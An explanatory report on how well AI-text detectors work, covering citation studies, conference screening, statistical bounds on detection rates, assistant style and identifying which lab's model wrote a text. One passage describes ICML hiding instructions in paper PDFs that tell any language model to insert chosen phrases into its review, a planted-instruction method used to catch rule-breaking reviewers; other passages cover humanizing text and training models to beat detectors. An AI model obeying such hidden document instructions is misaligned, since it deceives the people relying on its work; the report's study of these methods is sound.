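*Synthetic Sources?* studied how often AI search services cite AI-written pages. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about health, politics and the environment, and collected 26,266 different sources from the answers. They could extract text from 19,154 of these, and Pangram labeled 3,056 of those, or 16%, as AI or likely AI. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

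Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on the researchers' laboratory test, so the researchers tried a more realistic one. They took 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI text. Pangram classified 33 of the articles as human, and GPTZero classified 32 as human. If a model wrote all 105, Pangram missed about 31% of them, and correcting for those misses would raise the share of AI sources from 16% to about 23%.

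But the researchers could not confirm that every article was AI-written. The detectors disagreed on 19 articles, so both must have labeled the same 23 as human-written. If all the articles were AI-written and the detectors' misses were independent, both would have labeled only about ten as human-written. Either the detectors tend to miss the same AI articles, or people wrote some of the articles. If people wrote all 23, Pangram missed only ten of the other 82, and the corrected share falls to about 18%.

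The researchers present their 16% as a lower bound. That is reasonable if Pangram rarely flags human web pages, but they had tested this on only 200 human texts. The difference between Copilot and ChatGPT is more reliable than either figure. If the two cited AI pages equally often, Pangram would have to be almost four times as good at detecting the ones Copilot cites as the ones ChatGPT cites.

### Screening papers at NeurIPS 2026

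NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, acted on detector results for individual papers. Its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required authors to write the papers themselves and use AI only for minor changes such as copy-editing. The organizers ran the submissions through Pangram 3.3.2, which scores a paper by the share of its segments it labels as AI (NeurIPS, 2026). Pangram labeled every segment as AI in 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2%).

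The organizers were surprised and looked for errors. As a control, they tested 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference with similar papers, and all had fewer than half of their segments flagged. They then shortened the segments from about 300 words to about 100, so that a little AI text would not get a long passage flagged. This cut the share of submissions scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. The shorter segments also made Pangram less sensitive, and three of ten papers that ChatGPT had written for the test now scored below 90%.

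The organizers combined the scores with other information:

| Pangram score | Other grounds | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 | Rejected |
| At least 80% | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone with at least one scoring this high | 79 | Rejected |
| At least 50% | The authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected |
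| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors proved that they had followed the rule |

Authors in the first three groups, which covered 178 papers (18.4% of submissions), normally could not appeal. Those in the last group had until June 15 to supply a version history, marking one draft from before the AI edits and one from after, and to show that the AI had added no new substance.

The result is strong evidence about the whole track. By the rule of three, the control papers are consistent with a false positive rate of up to 1.9%, or about 18 of the 969 submissions, and far more than that scored above 50%. The evidence against a single paper is weaker, because the organizers had to distinguish forbidden uses of AI from permitted ones. To test whether Pangram could do this, they had GPT-5.5 edit or write passages based on ten of the FAccT papers. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden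 uses and none of the permitted ones, but with ten passages, the true error rate for a permitted use could still be as high as about 26%. A paper would need many such errors to score 90%, though one polished throughout with the same tool could contain many.

The additional grounds are also less independent than they seem. Authors who didn't use AI and authors who lie about using it would both declare no AI use, so the declaration can't be used to distinguish them. Another rejected paper by the same author may reflect the same writing habits. The version history is better evidence because it records how the authors wrote the paper.

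### What institutions require besides a score

Other scientific institutions have required stronger evidence. In 2026, ICLR used detectors only to decide which papers and reviews its senior reviewers should check. It promised to act on a paper only if those reviewers found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. According to CERN Courier (2026), the preprint server arXiv can suspend authors for a year, but its scientific director requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's comments left in the text.

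ICML, another machine-learning conference, did not use commercial detectors. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organizers hid instructions in each paper's PDF telling any language model to include two specific phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person would almost never use both by chance. The method caught 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI, and a person checked each one. The organizers put the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001. They could calculate this because they had chosen the phrases themselves, whereas a detector's error rate is estimated from other people's writing. But the method misses anyone who rewrites the output or finds the instructions.

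Universities rarely have such clean evidence. RNZ (2025) reports that Australian Catholic University said it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's AI detector was the only evidence. In England and Wales, OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university, which must weigh a detector's report against other evidence, such as notes, drafts, earlier work and an oral examination on the essay's content.

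Even invented references may not settle a case. In another case from the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, Turnitin flagged a postgraduate's essay that also cited nonexistent sources. The student blamed poor record-keeping and supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university failed the student without explaining why it found this evidence unconvincing, but agreed to reconsider after the ombudsman raised concerns.

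American courts have mostly examined whether the university's procedure was fair. In January 2026 a New York judge annulled Adelphi University's finding against Orion Newby, a first-year student whose essay had received a Turnitin score of 100%. Marber (2026) explains in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* that the professor had later sent an email that undermined the accusation, and that the official who decided the case also handled the appeal. Adelphi had also ignored results from two other detectors that rated the essay as human-written. The judge did not rule on which detector was right or whether Turnitin's is reliable.

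A university can also win in court without a detector. Steptoe's *AI and plagiarism in higher education* contrasts Newby's case with that of a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled over an exam. The professor had relied on differences between the exam answers and the student's earlier writing, and on ideas the course had not covered. A federal court dismissed the student's complaint because he had received detailed notice of the allegations, an advocate, a full hearing and an appeal.

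## Does a low detection rate mean that a model writes like a human?

If a detector flags less of a model's text than before, that doesn't show that the text has become more like a person's, because the detector may just be bad at recognizing that text. Some researchers still draw that conclusion when they use detectors to judge models instead of documents.

### From 42.5% to 8.1%

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content*, had ChatGPT produce research abstracts in tasks that gave it increasing amounts of human material. They ran 300 of these abstracts per task in each of three fields through GPTZero, along with the human originals. They also built their own classifier, CheckGPT, and trained a separate copy on 40,000 human and 40,000 ChatGPT abstracts for each combination of task, field and prompt.

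| What ChatGPT received | What it wrote | GPTZero caught | GPTZero wrongly flagged | CheckGPT caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The title | The whole abstract | 42.5% | 0.3% | At least 99.9% |
| The first half | The second half | 22.2% | 2.1% | At least 99.4% |
| The whole abstract | A polished version | 8.1% | 3.0% | At least 99.2% |

GPTZero's figures are averages across computer science, physics, and the humanities and social sciences. CheckGPT's are its lowest results for any field or prompt.

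Liu and colleagues comment that ChatGPT's text looks more "human-like" to GPTZero when ChatGPT has more to work from. That is a fair description of GPTZero in 2023, but it would be a poor description of the abstracts. CheckGPT caught nearly all the polished ones and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.7% of the human ones. In physics, GPTZero flagged 2.3% of the polished abstracts and 4.3% of the human originals. If a low rate meant human-like writing, ChatGPT would be writing more like a physicist than physicists do. (The difference is only about six abstracts out of 300, so it is probably chance.)

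The falling rate may still mean that the polished abstracts were more like human writing. A simpler classifier, which used hand-picked features such as sentence length and word choice, also did much worse on them, with an F1 score of about 0.8 instead of 0.97. The polished text was probably closer to human writing on those features, which is unsurprising because ChatGPT started from the author's own sentences. But in that case the detection rate partly measures how much of the author's text survived.

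### What a detection rate can prove

The *total variation distance* between two sources of text is the largest gap in probability that any yes-or-no test can find between them. Suppose abstracts by a model and by people differ only in how they open (the percentages are invented):

| Opening | Model's abstracts | Human abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| "This study" | 50% | 20% |
| "Here we show" | 30% | 30% |
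| "We found" | 20% | 50% |

A test that flags "This study" catches 50% of the model's abstracts and 20% of the human ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. No other test has a larger gap, so the distance is 0.3. A test that flags "Here we show" catches the same share of both, so anyone who relied on it alone would wrongly conclude that the model opens its abstracts exactly as people do.

In general, if P is the model's distribution of texts and Q is the human one, then

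TV(P, Q) = the maximum of |P(A) − Q(A)| over every possible set of texts A

A detector with a fixed threshold picks out one such set, the texts that it flags. For that set, P(A) is the detection rate D and Q(A) is the false positive rate F. The gap for one set can't exceed the maximum over all sets, so

TV(P, Q) ≥ D − F

This inequality gives only a lower bound on the distance. If a detector catches 90% of a model's texts and flags 1% of human ones, the distance is at least 0.89, so the model's writing must differ from the human writing in the test. If the detector catches only 5% of the model's texts and flags the same 1% of human texts, the distance could be anywhere from 0.04 to 1.

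The Muse-Glimmer results from Nakajima and Mizuno show how much a detection rate can understate the distance between a model's text and human text. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of the rewrites, so the distance is at least 0.03. The detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's own text caught 97.4%, so the distance is at least 0.96. Both lower bounds are correct, but someone with only the first detector might have wrongly concluded that Muse-Glimmer writes like a scientist.

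Which of two models seems to write more like a human can depend on the detector. The detector trained on GPT-4 text hardly ever flags GPT-5.4, so it ranks GPT-5.4 as the more human writer. The detectors trained on text from the GPT-5.6 models hardly ever flag GPT-4 and rank the two the other way round.

No single test can show that a model writes like a person, because the distance between model and human text is defined by the test that best separates them, and another test might do better. But if several strong detectors, each trained on plenty of the model's own text, did no better than chance, that would be good evidence against a large difference. A low detection rate from a detector that wasn't trained on any of the model's text is much weaker evidence.

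### Trivial differences and long texts

The distance includes every difference, however trivial. A model that wrote exactly like a person but put two spaces after every period would have a distance close to 1 from people who use one space. A high detection rate therefore shows that two sets of files differ, but not that a reader would care. Nakajima and Mizuno mostly removed this problem by converting typography to a common form before training. CheckGPT probably learned more than formatting, since it had F1 scores above 0.95 on nine of 15 unfamiliar collections without retraining, but it scored about 0.4 on two collections of very short answers.

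The distance also depends on how long the texts are. Suppose a habit appears in 60% of a model's sentences and 40% of human ones. For single sentences, a test for the habit gives a distance of 0.2. Now suppose the test is run on passages of 25 sentences and flags those where at least 13 sentences have the habit. If the sentences are independent, it flags 85% of the model's passages and 15% of the human ones. The distance has risen to about 0.7, although the model writes each sentence just as before. A claim that a model is "indistinguishable from a human" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind and length of text.

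### Assistant style and machine origin

If detectors responded to machine writing in general, they should flag base models about as often as post-trained ones. Anand, Singh and colleagues tested this in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (May 2026), using the openings of 500 human-written essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and opinion pieces.

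The study compared three continuations of each opening: the human author's own, one from a base model, and one from the post-trained version of the same model. It kept an AI continuation only if its length was within 20% of the human one's, and it excluded base-model text that had broken down.

| Detector | Base-model text flagged | Post-trained text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 9.2% | 98.5% |
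| GPTZero | 2.9% | 84.5% |

A machine wrote every text in this table, so machine origin can't explain the difference.

#### Overlap with existing text

Anand and colleagues also compared the continuations without using a detector. They assembled a reference collection of roughly 600 billion tokens, nearly all from before 2023. For each word in a continuation, a program finds the longest run of words that starts there and also occurs, word for word, somewhere in the collection. The *overlap density* is the average length of these runs:

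density = (ℓ1 + ℓ2 + … + ℓN) ÷ N

Here ℓ1 is the length of the run that starts at the first word, and N is the number of words. Suppose the text is "the cat sat on the piano", and the collection contains "the cat sat on the mat" and "on the piano" but not "sat on the piano". The runs starting at each successive word are five, four, three, three, two and one words long, so the density is 18 ÷ 6, or 3.

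| Kind of text | Human | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Short stories | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Student essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| News articles | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |

Base-model text falls between human and post-trained text in all five rows. The human scores are probably too high, because the collection includes some of the sources of the human texts, such as Reddit stories and essays from the website IvyPanda. The gap between base and post-trained models is more informative, but it doesn't measure only style, since a base model that had memorized passages from the web would also score high.

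#### How much the prompts matter

Part of the gap could come from the prompts, which differed between the two kinds of model. Base models had to continue 75 to 100 tokens of the human text. Post-trained models received an instruction, such as to write a news article about a certain event, and had to begin with the first 50 tokens. When Anand and colleagues gave both versions of three models the same raw text to continue, the detection rate was still 31 to 90 percentage points higher for the post-trained versions. The smallest gap is far below the 89 points in the main comparison, which used Pangram, so the prompt can matter a lot for some models.

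These results suggest that Pangram and GPTZero respond largely to the style of an AI assistant. It is less clear why they label so much base-model text as human. That text may be closer to human writing, as the overlap scores suggest, or the detectors may have had little of it in their training data, as Pangram did in 2025. Training a detector on base-model text could help settle the question.

Base models can have low detection rates without writing well. Anand and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare pairs of continuations from base and post-trained models, and it rated the post-trained one more fluent in about 94% of pairs and more relevant in about 97%. They also altered the internal workings of post-trained models to weaken the assistant style, which made most of the models much harder to detect but reduced their fluency somewhat.

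#### Better answers that were easier to detect

Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, tested one older model, Llama-7B, at successive stages of post-training. On general requests, GPTZero's AUROC rose from 0.59 for the base model to 0.70 after training on examples and 0.81 after further training on preferences. Over the same stages, the model's win rate against a much stronger model, as scored by an automatic judge based on GPT-4, rose from 1% to 9% and then 21%. The answers became easier to detect as they improved, so low detectability is not a sign of quality either.

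This evidence is weaker than the matched comparison. Xu and Zubiaga used only 100 AI texts and 100 human texts in each test. The later versions wrote longer answers, which are easier to classify. The human texts were answers to biomedical questions, while the model responded to requests on many subjects, so GPTZero may have picked up the difference in topic. On a different task, which used questions from the StackExchange forums, GPTZero's AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then fell back to 0.72.

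### What readers notice

Human readers' results vary as widely as those of detectors, so they may not be a better standard for human-likeness. Liu and colleagues asked 155 academics and graduate students to judge three abstracts each, some human and some written or polished by ChatGPT. The readers were right 48.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another 87 people, who first studied three labeled pairs of human and ChatGPT abstracts, were right 61.7% of the time. The detector CheckGPT was right more than 99% of the time on such abstracts.

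People who often use language models for writing are much better at recognizing AI text than people who rarely or never do. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested both groups on 300 nonfiction articles, half written by people and half by models given the same titles and subtitles. The four readers who rarely or never used models for writing flagged 57% of GPT-4o's articles as AI-written, along with 52% of the human ones. The five frequent users flagged 93% of GPT-4o's articles on average and very few human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

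The table shows the share of AI articles that some of the readers and detectors caught. Each column covers 30 articles. OpenAI's o1-pro wrote those in the last column, with instructions on how to make its text seem human.

| Reader or detector | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five experts | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| The weakest expert | 86.7% | 100% | 16.7% | 0% |
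| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 96.7% | 76.7% | 46.7% |
| Binoculars, strict threshold | 96.7% | 80.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

o1-pro, then a new kind of model, probably didn't write far more like a person than GPT-4o did, even though Binoculars caught it much less often. By majority vote, the experts missed only one of its 30 ordinary articles, and Pangram missed none. The experts did find the task a little harder, since their average confidence fell from 4.39 to 4.21 out of 5.

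Individual experts failed much as detectors do on unfamiliar models. One expert relied too much on informality as a sign of a human writer and caught only 16.7% of o1-pro's articles. Another, who had never used Claude and looked mainly for typical AI vocabulary, caught 80% of Claude's articles but also flagged 30% of the human articles in the same batch as AI-written.

The bound on total variation distance applies to readers too. For GPT-4o's articles, the inexperienced readers' verdicts imply a distance of at least 0.05, and the experts' majority verdict implies one close to 1. Russell and colleagues recruited the other four experts because their backgrounds resembled that of one reader who had done almost perfectly, so the group doesn't represent the public. The bound still holds, because one good test is enough to prove a difference, but the inexperienced group, though small, is a better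 guide to whether ordinary readers would notice it.

### When readers prefer the AI text

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares detector results with readers' preferences. Three AI systems (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and writers with graduate training in creative writing wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers compared the excerpts in pairs without knowing who had written them. Some readers had the same graduate training as the writers, and others were college-educated general readers.

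Detectors flagged 97% of the AI excerpts when the model had only a prompt with examples to follow. They flagged 3% when the researchers instead *fine-tuned* a model, or trained it further, on an author's books. Both groups of readers preferred the fine-tuned model's excerpts to the human experts' excerpts, and the general readers preferred them by a wider margin.

In this case, a very low detection rate accompanied writing that people liked. Fine-tuning may have replaced the assistant style with one closer to the author's. But the 3% detection rate alone isn't enough to conclude that, because commercial detectors may have been trained on little text from models fine-tuned on a single novelist. A detector trained on such text might catch most of it, as happened with Muse-Glimmer.

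The readers' consistent preference for the AI excerpts is evidence that those excerpts differed from the human ones. If the two sources wrote identically, readers would choose each about half the time. Whether a model writes like a human is a separate question from whether it writes as well as one, and a detector tests neither directly.

### Detectors as a cheap probe

Detectors are still useful for comparing sources of text, mainly because they are cheap. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 14,200 abstracts through Pangram, and having five people read each abstract at that price would have cost $142,000. Other researchers can also repeat a measurement with the same version of a detector, because its results don't change with fatigue or practice, as a human reader's can.

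A tester can use detection rates to look for changes in a model's writing. If the prompts, lengths and detector version stay the same and the rate changes by much more than chance would explain, the text has changed. The 89-point gap between base and post-trained text is strong evidence of such a change, even if Pangram is a poor judge of human-likeness. The detector doesn't show what changed, so the tester needs other measures, such as overlap with existing text or comments from readers.

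#### Ceilings

Detection rates close to 100% can't show whether one model writes much more like a person than another. Pangram flagged between 95.6% and 100% of the text from each of the 11 post-trained models that Anand and colleagues tested. It flagged 99.2% of the texts from the smallest, a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, and 98.2% of those from the 32-billion-parameter version. With 500 texts from each model, that is a difference of about five texts.

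A detector that flags 0% of the text from two models can't show which is closer to human writing, or whether either is close. Harder tests, such as those with shorter passages or a stricter limit on false positives, can spread the results out. The detector's raw scores may also help if they vary enough, but GPTZero's were almost all-or-nothing in the Chicago study.

#### When the score becomes the target

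A detection rate is a much weaker measure of how human-like a model's writing is once someone uses it to choose or train the model. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all with a true detection rate of 90%, and tests each on 100 texts. The lowest measured rate will typically be around 84%, by luck. If the developer picks that version and reports its rate, the model will seem to have become more human-like even though its true rate is still 90%.

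A fresh set of texts would correct that mistake, because the rate would return to about 90%. But if the developer had trained the model to get low scores from the detector, the rate would stay low on new texts too. Such training can remove the features that the detector uses and leave other differences from human writing in place.

Detectors and expert readers can disagree widely about the same text. GPTZero's detection rate was 30 percentage points lower for o1-pro's humanized articles than for its ordinary ones, but the experts' majority verdict identified all 30 humanized articles as AI-written. Xu, Zhong and colleagues use repeated paraphrasing to raise a text's "human-likeness", which they measure with detector verdicts. Their method should also be tested with experienced readers and a new detector trained on the paraphrased text. If they can still tell it from human writing, the paraphrasing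 has mostly exploited weaknesses in the old detector.

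## Do similar detection rates mean that two models write alike?

Two models can have the same detection rate and still write very differently, because the rate doesn't show what the flagged texts have in common. A lower rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a model writes more like a human, since the detector may have been trained on less of that model's text.

### Equal rates, different text

Suppose two models write café reviews and never use the same word. The first typically writes sentences like "The cozy atmosphere truly elevates every visit", and the second "Great espresso, zero complaints, would return tomorrow". A detector trained on both flags any review that contains "truly elevates", which occurs in 98% of the first model's reviews, or "zero complaints", which occurs in 98% of the second's. At least one of the two phrases occurs in 1% of human reviews. Both models therefore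 have a detection rate of 98%, but their vocabulary divergence is 1, the highest possible value.

The PNAS experiment contains a similar case, although real models share most of their words. The pooled detector, trained on rewrites by all 23 model versions, caught 94.4% of GPT-4's rewrites and 94.8% of GPT-5.4's. But the detector that Nakajima and Mizuno trained only on GPT-4 caught almost none of GPT-5.4's rewrites, so the two models must differ in the features that this detector learned.

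The pooled detector also caught GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick at similar rates, 95.8% and 97.4%. Two people compared 40 rewrites by each model with the original abstracts, without knowing which model had written which, and noted recurring changes. Nakajima and Mizuno then counted some of them:

| Change from the original abstract | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| More words | 21 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
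| More em dashes | 13 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Fewer uses of "we" | 7 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| More uses of "our" | 8 of 40 | 21 of 40 |

Commercial detectors also learn from many models' text and use one "AI" label for all of it. Pangram's internal state often reveals which model family wrote a text, but its verdict doesn't identify the family.

### What a difference in rates proves

A difference in rates is more informative, provided that both models wrote from the same prompts and at the same length. If one detector flags 90% of the first model's texts and 60% of the second's, the two models write differently, and the total variation distance between them is at least 0.3, the gap between the rates. A small gap, such as 90% versus 94% with 100 texts from each model, may be due to chance. Pangram flagged 93.5% of GPT-5's rewrites of PNAS abstracts and 20.2% of Muse-Glimmer's, so the distance between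 those two models is at least about 0.73.

A gap between two models' detection rates doesn't show which one writes more like people. Suppose a detector flags café reviews that contain "truly elevates", a phrase found in 1% of human reviews. One model uses the phrase in 60% of its reviews but otherwise writes exactly as people do. Another uses it in only 20% but opens every review with "Verdict:", which no person does. The detector catches the second model less often, although anyone who noticed the opening could identify all its reviews.

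Retraining can help to separate the two explanations for a low rate. Nakajima and Mizuno compared detectors trained on a vendor's earlier versions with detectors trained on the new version itself, using their two-step prompt and two simpler ones:

| Prompt | Papers | GPT-5 caught, before and after retraining | Muse-Glimmer caught, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step rewrite | 3,955 | 26.6%, then 100.0% | 3.8%, then 97.4% |
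| Two-step rewrite, small test | 495 | 10.2%, then 99.0% | 2.6%, then 84.6% |
| Rewrite in academic language | 498 | 5.8%, then 93.7% | 15.3%, then 77.1% |
| Improve clarity and coherence | 494 | 7.9%, then 95.1% | 7.1%, then 75.3% |

GPT-5's low detection rate was almost entirely due to a gap in the detectors' training. Such a gap also explained most of Muse-Glimmer's low rate, but in the three small tests the retrained detectors still caught 14 to 20 percentage points less of its text than of GPT-5's. With eight times as many papers, the difference shrank to 2.6 points. Muse-Glimmer's traces therefore seem to be fainter and take more examples to learn.

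That doesn't necessarily mean Muse-Glimmer writes more like a human, because it may have kept more of the human author's text. With the two-step prompt, it kept an average of 90.4% of the numbers in the original abstracts, the highest share of all 23 versions.

### When the training texts are known

Detection rates can be good evidence of a shared style if the tester knows what texts the detector was trained on. A detector whose AI examples all came from GPT-4o can recognize Llama 3.3 only by features that the two models share, so its near-perfect results on Llama 3.3 are evidence of a similar style. Detectors trained on one model tended to do worse on another the more the two models' vocabularies differed. The rank correlation was −0.81 for the two-step prompt and weaker for the two simpler prompts, at −0.66 and −0.73, in tests of the same size.

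Similar detection rates from commercial detectors don't show that two models write alike, because the companies don't publish their full training data. If Pangram catches two models equally often, the models may write alike, or Pangram's developers may have trained it on plenty of text from each.

### Telling models apart

A more direct way to compare two models' styles is to check whether their texts can be told apart. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) found that even a simple classifier based on short sequences of words could often identify which model wrote a text. Llama models of different sizes wrote very similarly, but models in some other families were less alike.

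*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) gave several models the same prompts and trained a classifier to recognize which one had written each answer. The classifier was highly accurate across many combinations of models. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, it was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Shuffling the words in each answer barely reduced the accuracy, so much of the difference between models is in their choice of words rather than the order.

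#### Asking a model which lab wrote a text

The newest test needs no special training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to name the source of each of 2,542 English texts, which were written by 34 models from 11 labs. Each of the 34 wrote stories, news articles and op-eds from the same 75 prompts. The five judges had no web access and no list of candidates.

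| Judge | Right lab, for texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right lab, for texts from the other eight labs | Right version, for all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The first three judges could therefore tell Claude, GPT and Gemini apart almost perfectly. In Epoch AI's test earlier in the year, Pangram had caught every plain-prompt passage by models from those three families, so its detection rates were identical even though the families write differently.

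The judges also explained their answers, and the best three described the families in similar ways. In their descriptions, GPT hedges its claims and often uses aphorisms, Claude writes with dry wit and treats opposing views charitably, and Gemini uses many intensifiers and clichés. The explanations also cited punctuation, such as GPT's curly quotation marks and the spaces around Claude's dashes. Some of the judges' accuracy may therefore come from typography, which Nakajima and Mizuno had largely standardized in their experiment.

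A judge can also score high on one lab's texts by naming that lab too often. A judge that always answered "OpenAI" would be right about every OpenAI text. GPT-6.1 Sol came fairly close to this. It answered "OpenAI" for 1,808 of the 2,542 texts, and only 14% of those answers were right. Even Claude Fable 5.2 was right only 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% when it answered "OpenAI".

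### Distillation or a default answer

The three best judges mistakenly attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models, xAI's Grok 4.7 and MiniMax's M3 to GPT.

One explanation is *distillation*, training a model on another model's output. The new model can pick up the other's style along with its abilities. According to a US government advisory cited by Desai and colleagues, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. They also cite a report by Anthropic that Zhipu ran a 17-day distillation campaign against Claude Opus 4.8 shortly before releasing GLM-5.3. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

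The other explanation is that a judge names a famous lab when it doesn't recognize the writer. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that most models favored GPT and Claude when asked who had written a text, and suggested that the models associate good writing with a few leading families. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon probably guessed this way with the older Kimi K2, since they attributed 88% and 93% of its texts to Claude but cited few of the traits that set Claude apart.

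The default explanation works less well for Kimi K3. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6, but for none of those by K3. K3's newness alone can't explain the drop, because Fable 5.2 named the right lab for every text by GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which also came out after Fable 5.2's training cutoff. K3's style evidently differs from that of earlier Kimi models. The judges also cited Claude's traits, such as dry wit, much more often for K3 than for its predecessors.

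#### A check that doesn't use a language model

A judge's explanation could be a rationalization of an answer it had already chosen, so Desai and colleagues also compared the models with *Burrows' Delta*, a standard measure of similarity in writing style. They counted the 150 most common words and 16 other features, such as dashes and sentence length. They then converted each count to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The distance between models A and B is the average gap between their scores:

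Delta = (|a1 − b1| + |a2 − b2| + … + |aN − bN|) ÷ N

Here a1 and b1 are the two models' z-scores on the first feature, and N is the number of features. With only two features, if A scores 1.0 on "the" and −0.5 on dashes, and B scores 0.6 and 0.1, the gaps are 0.4 and 0.6, and the distance is 0.5. Two random halves of one model's texts are about 0.2 apart, so that is roughly the smallest distance to expect.

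The newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models, except the smaller Qwen3.8, were at a distance of 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest Claude, GPT or Gemini model. These labs' earlier models were at least 0.27 away. The closer a model was to Claude relative to GPT by this measure, the more of its texts the judges tended to attribute to Claude (rank correlation 0.85).

Recent models from several labs also share a dense style, which might have made them look alike even without distillation. After a statistical adjustment for six measures of density, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models were still closest to a GPT model. But the adjustment roughly halved Kimi K3's shift toward Claude, so the dense style may account for much of that shift.

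This is good evidence that the newest models resemble Claude or GPT, and that the judges weren't only guessing. It is weaker evidence of distillation, because models can also come to write alike by training on the same web pages, many of which now contain AI text. Reports of distillation also don't always match the judges' answers. Anthropic says Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.7, but Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 89% of Qwen3.6's texts to Alibaba.

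Two models can write similarly enough to fool a judge without being identical. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found that distilled models and lightly adapted versions of a single base model keep detectable traces of their own. These traces weakened when the wording changed, but didn't disappear.

### Prompted models as detectors

Desai and colleagues also asked language models whether a person or an AI had written a text, and compared the answers with Pangram 4.1's. The test used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including 16,149 texts written entirely by AI. They measured the false positive rates on 9,687 English texts written by people.

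| Detector | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 0.10% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.10% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 2.15% |

Pangram flagged none of the human texts and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, a difference too small to rank them by. Bradley Emi, a co-author of the paper, works at Pangram, but the main result, that general-purpose models can match Pangram's product, doesn't especially favor the company. GPT-6.1 Sol also cost $27 per 1,000 documents at standard prices, compared with $376 for Pangram.

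The two detectors agreed less on new text. On 1,000 American news articles and op-eds from November 2026, Pangram labeled 188 as AI. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 78% of those and 0.5% of the rest, about 151 articles in total. Nobody knows which articles were written by AI, so either detector could be closer to the truth. Either way, their almost equal detection rates on the public collections didn't guarantee the same verdicts on other text.

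Language models prompted to judge whether text is AI-written could help compare model families because they are trained differently from commercial detectors. They might have other biases, such as toward their own developer's text. Desai and colleagues found little sign of this in a small test on stories, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave higher AI scores to GPT-6.1 Sol's stories than to Claude's.

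### A test that separates detector bias from style

Suppose a detector catches 95% of one model's text and 60% of another's. A tester who wants to know whether the gap comes from detector bias or from the models' writing could proceed as follows:

1. Give both models the same prompts, in one genre, and ask for the same length. Discard pairs whose lengths differ much, and standardize the typography.
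2. Collect several thousand human texts in that genre, and set each detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of them. If a product returns only labels, report its false positive rate instead.
3. Run several detectors, including at least one prompted model, and record their versions.
4. Train a new classifier for each model, with the same design and number of examples, and test it on new prompts. Train another to tell the two models apart.
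5. Measure the vocabulary divergence between the models, and between two halves of each model's own texts as a baseline.
6. Ask people who often use language models to judge the texts without knowing their source. Ask them which texts are human, and which of the AI texts came from the same model.

The results would have different meanings:

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The gap closes at the new thresholds | The original threshold caused it |
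| The gap remains, but the new classifiers catch both models equally often | The original detector's training probably covered one model better than the other |
| The new classifiers and the readers also catch one model less often | That model's texts are probably closer to human writing in this genre |
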